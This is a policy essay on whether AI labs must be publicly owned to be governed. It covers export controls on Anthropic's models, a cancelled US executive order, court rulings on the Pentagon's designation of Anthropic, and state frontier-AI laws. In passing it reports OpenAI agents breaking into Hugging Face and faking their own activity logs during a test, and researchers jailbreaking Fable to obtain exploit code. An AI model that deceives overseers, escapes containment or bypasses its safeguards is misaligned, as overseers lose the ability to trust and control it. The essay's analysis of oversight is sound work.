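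But facts only help an overseer who can judge them. When a central bank explains its decisions poorly, legislators can still question its governor and appoint a different one, so one weak check doesn't disable the others. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* argues that if a body is vastly more capable than its overseers, the checks fail together, because they all depend on the overseers being able to tell good performance from bad. The paper's main case is a superintelligence that holds public authority, which is quite different from a regulated company, but it argues that the same pattern applies wherever an AI system's abilities outgrow the tools for understanding it. This helps the threshold version because it gives a reason to expect rules to fail suddenly, and to doubt that their success today shows they will keep working.

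The paper also distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from outsiders from reasoning that no human could follow. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will reoffend, although its developer kept the method as a trade secret. A public owner could have published the method, but public ownership wouldn't help people understand reasoning that no human could follow. Regulators may be able to regulate a model without following its reasoning, because they can still count the chips it runs on.

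### Rules that arrive late

The AI Act entered into force in 2024, but the AI Office could not compel developers to do anything until two years later. Anthropic announced Mythos during that gap. New York's RAISE Act became law in March 2026 but does not take effect until January 2027. Just Security's April 2026 essay *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* objects that Anthropic alone decided to hold Mythos back and that no government could have stopped a general release.

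The gap may widen as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. Transformer reports that Claude writes over 80 percent of Anthropic's code, and that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months. If research that now takes a year took a month, a consultation of ordinary length would outlast several generations of models.

But a regulator with a standing power to license or veto needs no new rule for each model. Just Security proposes licences for the largest training runs and a power to pause a release when a model crosses a preset threshold. An official could order such a pause in a day. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) reports that by late June an American export-control order had led Anthropic to pull Mythos, so the essay's claim that governments were helpless was soon out of date. However,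 the proposed pause would begin only when a developer wanted to release a model, so it would miss anything like the July break-in.

### The order that Trump did not sign

Companies with enough influence can stop a rule before it exists. After Mythos appeared, US officials spent weeks drafting an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give federal agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump* quotes a clause that ruled out reading the scheme as a licensing requirement. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated their support. President Trump planned to sign the order on Thursday 21 May, and some of the executives he had invited were already travelling to Washington.

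David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had seen the draft and signalled that he could accept it. He began to object late on Wednesday night, and on Thursday morning he called the president without warning White House staff, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls from Musk*, which cites reports in Politico and the Washington Post. Sacks argued that companies would feel compelled to wait for clearance regardless of the text, and that a later administration could turn the process against them. Officials replied that the order didn't cover minor updates and wouldn't bind a later administration. Trump called it off hours before the ceremony, telling reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

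Accounts differ on who else influenced Trump's decision not to sign the order. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also called Trump and helped persuade him. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that both men spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Musk called the story false and said Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and that Meta said much the same about Zuckerberg. One of Axios's sources thought the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Developments Today's *A planned AI security order has been paused at the White House* repeats a rumour that the order was paused because too few chief executives could get to Washington at short notice.

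Sacks's call is the best-supported part of the story, and Trump seems to have already been inclined to agree with him. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* attributes the industry's success to sympathisers in the vice president's office and the National Economic Council. This influence fell well short of a veto, since Trump signed a similar voluntary order twelve days later, with a review of up to 30 days (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

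Later events are better evidence of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to oversee. The administration decided not to publish the framework for these reviews, and officials discussed it with only a handful of companies present, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). In September Trump and six AI firms signed a safety accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated the draft. The one-page text has no penalties or timeline, as Stan (2026) notes in *‘This is a start’*.

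The political scientist Allison Stanger thinks such arrangements fail by design. In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, Stanger (2026) recalls that Facebook put more than $200 million into an Oversight Board to rule on its content decisions, but Zuckerberg rewrote the platform's speech rules in January 2025 without consulting the board.

However, the industry does not lobby as a bloc. Two of the leading labs wanted the order that Sacks helped to stop. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on leading firms to slow down, and Musk wanted safety measures to catch up. Voters also seem keener on rules than the White House is. Kahn cites a poll in which 87 percent of Republican voters wanted the government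 to be able to block models that threaten national security. The exact figure deserves some caution because the Future of Life Institute, which released the poll, campaigns for such rules.

### Who needs whom

A government may hesitate to restrain a company it relies on, even if no lobbyist has reached it. *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump's administration has treated AI as a way to deliver the economic growth it promised. In September, Trump vowed never to stifle the technology as he unveiled a chatbot that guides Americans through government services. Just Security observes that Washington depended on Anthropic in defence while openly at odds with it. Stanger cites the East India Company as a precedent, since it collected taxes and raised armies before the British Crown stepped in.

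The labs also depend on governments, though. They need chips that a few manufacturers produce, and governments already control where those chips may go. The export-control order on Anthropic also shows that a government can restrict a company whose products it wants. A state that relies on today's models could let people keep using them while banning the training of stronger ones.

A state might also lose some of its incentive to regulate on its citizens' behalf. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them. Citizens pay taxes, do the work and fill the army, so a government that neglects them becomes poorer and weaker. Votes and courts matter too, but this need helps keep them effective. If AI systems do the work and the companies that run them supply the revenue, a government loses little by ignoring everyone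 else. This can happen without any AI system rebelling, as employers and ministries each make the sensible choice to replace people with something cheaper. Meanwhile, AI firms can use their wealth and influence to help shape the laws that might have slowed the process.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares this to the resource curse. Governments funded by oil often invest little in their people, because their revenue doesn't depend on the people being educated or content. Advanced AI could have the same effect in rich democracies, since those in power would no longer profit from a productive population.

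Norway is the obvious counterexample, because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and kept them afterwards. Voters can also remove a government that doesn't need their taxes, as long as elections still work. The best reply is that oil never replaced Norwegian workers or soldiers, so Norway's case doesn't fully test the argument. No other country's does either, so the argument is plausible but mostly unproven.

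The argument doesn't obviously favour public ownership either. Norway and Saudi Arabia both hold controlling stakes in their national oil companies, but only Norway is a democracy. A government that owned a superintelligence would receive the revenue directly, without having to tax a company. Drago and Laine themselves warn against centralising AI to keep it safe, because whoever controlled it would need other people even less.

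### Barnett's closing window

The dangers discussed so far are that governments won't know enough or won't want to act. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments that had decided to stop AI development would still be able to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI. He starts from a plan for a halt in which states would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that would defeat the ban, and check on one another.

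The plan concentrates on training because a dangerous model is easiest to stop at that stage. A frontier model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a single hard drive. Once a dangerous model exists, no government can prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy.

Barnett identifies 15 ways governments could lose this option, several of which concern hardware. Most AI computing power now sits in relatively few large data centres, and a few factories make nearly all the best chips. But smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips more widely, and a government that expected a ban might stockpile some in secret. Even if inspectors could see most of the world's chips, the rest might be enough for one large training run. Developers are also learning to split one run across many small clusters,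 each of which could fall below the size that inspectors monitor.

Algorithmic progress makes a fixed computing threshold less effective over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. If a government set its limit at exactly the amount needed to train a dangerous model, then two years later a developer could train an equally capable one with a ninth of that amount on the low estimate, or 1/3,600 on the high one. The government can keep lowering the limit, but it then has to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps a single consumer graphics card.

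Releasing a model is even harder to undo. Several companies, including the Chinese lab DeepSeek, publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If a company published a catastrophically dangerous one, thousands of people might have copies before a regulator reacted. Theft could have the same result even if nobody intended it.

Barnett rates five of the 15 developments as almost impossible to reverse, including algorithmic progress and the creation or release of a dangerous model. He rates the political influence of AI companies as reversible. He also thinks governments will get no clear warning, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or what a model can do until someone trains it.

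He therefore wants governments to act early, with measures that cost relatively little:

- track existing AI chips, with location devices in new ones, and steer small buyers towards renting computing power in the cloud
- keep chip-making concentrated in a few places, through export controls on the equipment
- fund ways of telling from the hardware whether chips are training a model or merely running one
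- require developers to report capabilities and incidents, protect whistleblowers, and perhaps station inspectors permanently at the labs, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants
- start exchanging information with rivals, above all between the United States and China

None of these measures requires a government to own a lab. Some may worsen the other problems, because steering buyers towards a few giant cloud companies makes chips easier to count, but it also makes those companies harder to defy.

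The ratings are Barnett's judgments, and the range from 3 to 60 shows how little anyone knows about how fast the process is. His argument is also limited to what it would take to stop AI development with high assurance, and he says his measures matter less to governments content with legal liability or company safety reports. If the window closed, governments might lose the ability to halt AI but still be able to fine a negligent developer.

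### Would public ownership repair the damage?

The threshold version also needs a public owner to succeed where the regulator failed.

| Mechanism | What a public owner could change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden models | Officials could examine unreleased models and order new tests at once | They might not understand the results, and foreign labs would stay closed |
| Speed | The owner could stop or redirect work without passing a rule | Someone would still have to notice the danger in time |
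| Political power | The lab would have no private shareholders to lobby for | Politicians who dislike restraint would run it |
| Dependence | The company could not threaten to withhold its models | The state would still need the models and the staff |
| Citizens' leverage | The public could receive the income directly | The government would need taxpayers even less |
| Spread of chips, methods and weights | The owner could keep its own lab's models and research secret | Other labs, smuggled chips and models already published |

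Public ownership could help most with the problems of information and lobbying for profit. But the May episode does not clearly support nationalising the labs. If the federal government had owned them that spring, the president who called off the order would have had the power to decide how long to test a model before release.

Public ownership would do least to limit the spread of the technology, though it might help. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a national project in which the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. They list limited proliferation among its advantages and rate the risk of misuse as low, but they rate the risks of war, losing control of the AI and permanent authoritarian rule as high. Proliferation is limited largely through secrecy and control over other projects, and a government could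 forbid a private lab to publish its model weights without owning the lab. A nationalised lab would have no more power than a regulator to recall a model that people had already downloaded, or to stop a foreign lab from discovering the same methods.

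## How Washington restrained two labs it did not own

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a release, though it owned neither company. These two cases are the closest so far to a direct test of the strong precondition claim, which holds that rules on AI firms have no effect without public ownership.

### Eighteen days in June

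On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which bound no AI company. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that it was a narrower version of an order he had called off in May. The text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough for the scheme to cover. Their developers could choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. Under a separate clause, the scheme does not authorise compulsory licences.

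A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it complied by switching both models off for everyone that night. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and objected that a narrow flaw was no reason to recall a product that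 hundreds of millions of people could use.

So within hours, a government made a private AI firm do something it plainly did not want to do, which is enough to refute the strong version. The letter went to one company, but it imposed a licence requirement under a general statute, so it was not merely a command as opposed to a rule. Even if it were, it would be strange if governments could command firms they don't own but couldn't make rules for them.

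The threshold version is unaffected. The order worked because people at Anthropic obeyed it and were able to switch the models off. Neither would be certain with a superintelligence, which might resist or already be running somewhere its developer couldn't reach.

In the last full week of June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved, and OpenAI agreed without being ordered to. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI sent officials a list of customers and got feedback on it, but its executives couldn't explain how the officials chose among them. The executives also pointed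 out that the voluntary framework promised in Trump's order did not exist yet.

It is harder to say how much pressure this involved. OpenAI said it disliked the process but was cooperating because that looked like the best route to a wide release. It had also just seen a competitor lose its best products overnight, which probably made the request more persuasive. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the order to Anthropic, so fear can't explain all its cooperation.

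Meanwhile Commerce was relaxing its controls on Anthropic. A second letter, on 26 June, let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again but kept the restrictions on Fable, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. He reserved the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed, according to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

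### Was using Fable an export?

Governments use export controls to keep militarily useful technology away from rivals. The US Commerce Department can privately send a company what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, telling it that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Commerce has fairly regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. The letter to Anthropic was much broader than any it had sent before.

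Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation about goods that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The order, however, covered foreigners from every country, including Canadians with no ties to military intelligence.

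A more basic doubt is whether anyone had exported anything. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but not the model's weights, its trained parameters. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology itself is "released". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to say that answering a question releases the model.

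Commerce's own record supports that view. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department did not treat remote use of software as an export. All three were still on the department's website when the letter went out. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have it.

Commerce could respond that access to a model can be used to copy it. In distillation, a rival lab asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign labs of doing this. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this argument would probably fail because the regulations exempt a similar case. Showing a foreigner a finished program doesn't count as an export of this kind, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code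 from it.

The order's procedure was open to challenge too. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

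Whether the order was lawful hardly matters for the strong version, since Anthropic obeyed it anyway. But it matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to use the same power again, because a firm with less to lose might go to court and win. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic relied heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and an open fight with the administration could have spoiled the sale.

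### What the officials knew

The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model.

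Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Commerce had published no evidence when it acted, so outsiders had little to check the company's account against. Baran reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected that the ban was hindering legitimate defensive work. The ban was also poorly matched to the danger, because the letter required no licence for Americans, and a trick for getting past safeguards works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one.

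Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was among the models that matched Fable on these tasks. Commerce could not make Moonshot switch it off. Export controls may also not apply to open-weight models, because the regulations exempt software that is already widely available. We can therefore learn little from the June order about how a government would deal with a dangerous model that a foreign lab had built or that somebody had already published.

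Many of the objections concerned the lack of a standard. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick a letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what test Commerce had applied, whether it had applied the same test to other models, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked what the company would have to do to get its models back, and who would decide. When the controls ended twelve days later, it was still unclear which changes had satisfied Commerce, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

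Without a standard, other developers couldn't tell whether they would be restricted next, and nobody could easily show that officials had treated Anthropic fairly. Just Security reports speculation that the administration had singled out the company, given its earlier quarrel with the Pentagon. Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted Congress to set up a process with clear rules and a technical basis, and complained that the June order had neither.

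### What Anthropic agreed to

To get Fable back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main one. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The company made several promises as well:

- early access for government evaluators to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them
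- Anthropic staff to work beside those evaluators
- prompt reports of serious jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse
- a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research

Some of this extended work that Anthropic had done with federal agencies for almost two years. According to Baran, Lutnick's letter of 30 June also relied on a commitment to work with the government on release protocols for future models. So officials who had started with a crude ban on foreigners ended up with regular access to unreleased models, which is one of the main things public ownership is supposed to provide. Their access is weaker than an owner's would be, because it depends on one company's promises and the threat of another letter.

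### The Pentagon and the courts

The earlier dispute was over what the military could do with Claude. The terms governing the Pentagon's use forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. The account of later events, up to August, comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

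On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers who might compromise government systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as indispensable.

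Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military work. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a risk under two separate statutes. Challenges under the two statutes go to different courts, so Anthropic had to sue in both California and Washington.

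Judge Rita Lin in California provisionally blocked the measures in the spring, according to the law firm Jones Walker, and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, had not given the company a proper chance to respond first, and had exceeded its powers under the statute. The Pentagon's whole rationale was a four-page memo, mostly about secret access Anthropic might have to its models after delivery. By August the government accepted that there was no such access and that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind. The day after the designation became final, a senior Pentagon official had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

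The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* attributes much of the difference to the wording of the statutes.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
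| Does motive matter? | Yes, and Anthropic was acting in good faith | No, and training Claude to refuse tasks counts as manipulation |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because of the disagreement over contract terms |
| Result | Designation and wider bans struck down | Designation upheld for Pentagon work |

The judges' disagreement about motive is more troubling than their disagreement about wording. One court saw the dispute as censorship, and the other saw it as a failed negotiation. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in Washington, warned that the majority's reading would let the government brand any contractor for enforcing a lawful restriction it disliked. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department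 of War*.

Even so, the courts blocked much of what the government had tried to do. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but it may not make those contractors cut every tie with Anthropic. The agencies that Lin's injunction covers may not carry out Trump's order. However, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government needed to win only once to create serious trouble for contractors who use Claude.

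Unlike the June episode, the dispute also shows residual control rights making a practical difference. In June the government took only hours to make Anthropic stop doing something, but in February Anthropic refused to supply a product on the new terms the government wanted. Hegseth could punish the company for refusing, and he might have compelled it had he used the Defense Production Act, but an owner could simply have changed the terms and replaced any manager who objected.

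Washington's restraints on the two labs did not obviously benefit the public. Private ownership let a company hold out against a government that wanted fewer limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. People who want public ownership to make AI safer need to consider that the state may be less cautious than a private owner.

### Can ownership come before governance?

Some people who think about superintelligence assume governments will be passive. In a LessWrong post, testdrivenzen criticises the hope that a responsible company will win the race to build it and then stop everyone else from building a dangerous version. To do that, the company would have to gain control of every government on Earth, and testdrivenzen asks why governments would let it. Lutnick easily took Fable offline, which suggests that they might not, at least while companies still depend on courts, banks and electricity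 that governments control.

Public ownership can't be a precondition of all governance, as the strong version claims, because taking ownership by law is itself an act of governing. Suppose Congress passes Senator Sanders's plan and orders the largest AI companies to hand over half their stock. The law will work only if it binds companies that hate it and are still privately owned. If no rule can affect a privately owned AI firm, this one can't either, and the public never gets the shares. If the law does work, the government has governed a private AI firm before owning any of it.

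American law supports the same conclusion. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorised the seizure. Lin applied the same case to Trump's order against Anthropic and found that the company had not shown that Trump exceeded his constitutional powers. A president who tried to nationalise a lab by decree would also face the *Youngstown* precedent. He would probably need an act of Congress and courts willing to enforce it against the lab's owners.

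A government could avoid compulsion by buying the shares, if the owners were willing to sell. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so half the company would have cost more than $480 billion, even if the government's buying didn't raise the price. The state would then still need company law to make the managers respect its votes, so even a voluntary purchase depends on rules that bind the firm.

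Supporters of public ownership can accept all of this and still argue, with good reason, that ownership would let a politically weak government make a brief advantage last. Taking the shares requires one great effort, perhaps in the year after a disaster, when voters are angry and the companies are on the defensive. Regulation needs defending every year, including the quiet years when only lobbyists are paying attention. A government might manage to take the shares but be too weak to keep defending regulation.

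They can add that "switch it off" is about the easiest order to give, since the company can obey it in an evening and anyone with an account can check. Overseeing a lab's everyday decisions is much harder, and a threatening letter is a poor tool for it. US officials helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, yet they learned about the flaw from Amazon. This suggests that outsiders can miss a lot. But officials might have missed the flaw even if the government had owned the lab, since Anthropic's own testers had not stopped it before the launch.

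This reply is about how well, and for how long, a government can control a firm. It gives some support to the threshold version, because constant supervision may matter much more as models become more dangerous. But it does not defend the strong version, because anyone who makes it concedes that a government can already make a private lab obey.

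## What regulation short of ownership can reduce

A government that can make a private lab switch off a model may still have little influence over the everyday decisions that make accidents more or less likely. The main counterargument to the precondition claim is that rules can improve those decisions too, and are worth having even if they improve them only a little. As a hypothetical example, suppose AI firms have a 10 percent chance each year of causing a serious incident. The chance of at least one over five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. If rules cut the yearly risk to 7 percent, the five-year chance falls to 30 percent. Someone might support the rules for that reduction, even though most of the danger would remain.

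This argument relies on a modest idea of governing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that governing something does not mean controlling it absolutely. Governments often work through incentives such as fines, liability and easier access to markets, and Ball thinks frontier AI policy should aim for "a modicum of order". A defender of the threshold version can fairly answer that a modicum won't be enough for superintelligence. Before that point, though, the important question is whether actual rules produce anything like a cut from 10 percent to 7.

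### Disclosure and incident reports

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. Every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

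The public can read the plans and the release reports, apart from anything the company blacks out to protect trade secrets or security. Incident reports and the summaries on internal models go only to the state, and the public cannot get them through records requests.

The duty to follow the plan is probably the strongest part of the law, because it makes a voluntary promise enforceable. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. That is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and less for a bigger one. The company also writes the plan itself, and may weaken it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI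 Law* cites a Future of Life Institute index that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain red lines. SB 53 may not have caused this, but enforcing promises gives companies a reason to promise less.

Incident reporting failed in its first major case. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, a state official told a hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is physically hurt. A model deceiving its developer can count without any injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs during a test meant to measure hacking. Someone could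 argue that this met the definition, but the state did not make that argument.

Legislators had deliberately narrowed the definition. A California State Assembly bill analysis records that amendments limited some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it a month after the hack became public. The requested change, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security.

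New York's RAISE Act has shorter deadlines, but lawmakers removed its two strongest provisions in March 2026, before it took effect. One required a yearly outside audit, and the other banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that lawmakers wanted to bring the act closer to California's. They also created an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. From January, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without paying a fee and filing a statement that names some of its owners.

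Illinois went further in July with SB 315, which requires annual audits. Most of the law's duties take effect more than a year from now, according to the dates in National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
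| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Who gets the incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

In all three states the deadline shrinks to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

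California may soon catch up with Illinois. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that set up a register and credentials for AI auditors, though Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that neither requires developers to be audited. On 18 November he proposed mandatory independent testing, state safety standards and a power to order emergency shutdowns. The proposal also includes a power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom wants legislators, who return to work on 7 December, to pass these measures within 30 days, before he leaves office.

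An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs keep working with them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Newsom's expert panel therefore suggested that the state, rather than the companies, could assign auditors.

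### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws, and the Trump administration has been asking it to. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the White House said states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". Three months earlier, Trump had ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that would treat some of those laws as pre-empted. None of these moves is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, and the laws in California, New York and Illinois still stand.

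The pressure may still have had an effect. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's broader AI law, and in May, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a milder one. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement dropped important safety and testing requirements.

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of the three state laws. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would make the federal rules a minimum and allow stricter state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text is not out yet. Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January,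 and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they appear eager to investigate technology companies. State rules therefore seem less likely to be overridden than they did a year ago, though Trump could still veto a bill that protected them.

### Europe's duties on general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to reduce serious risks as well as report them, but it doesn't specify by how much or how to measure the reduction. Just Security considers this the act's central weakness, since each company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

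The European Commission gained enforcement powers in August that let it restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. It is also building secure test environments to examine advanced models without relying on the developers' word, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the EU AI Act in late August. It asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models already on the market. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the Commission. Companies that send incorrect or misleading answers risk a fine. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that if the answers are insufficient, officials can evaluate the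 model themselves.

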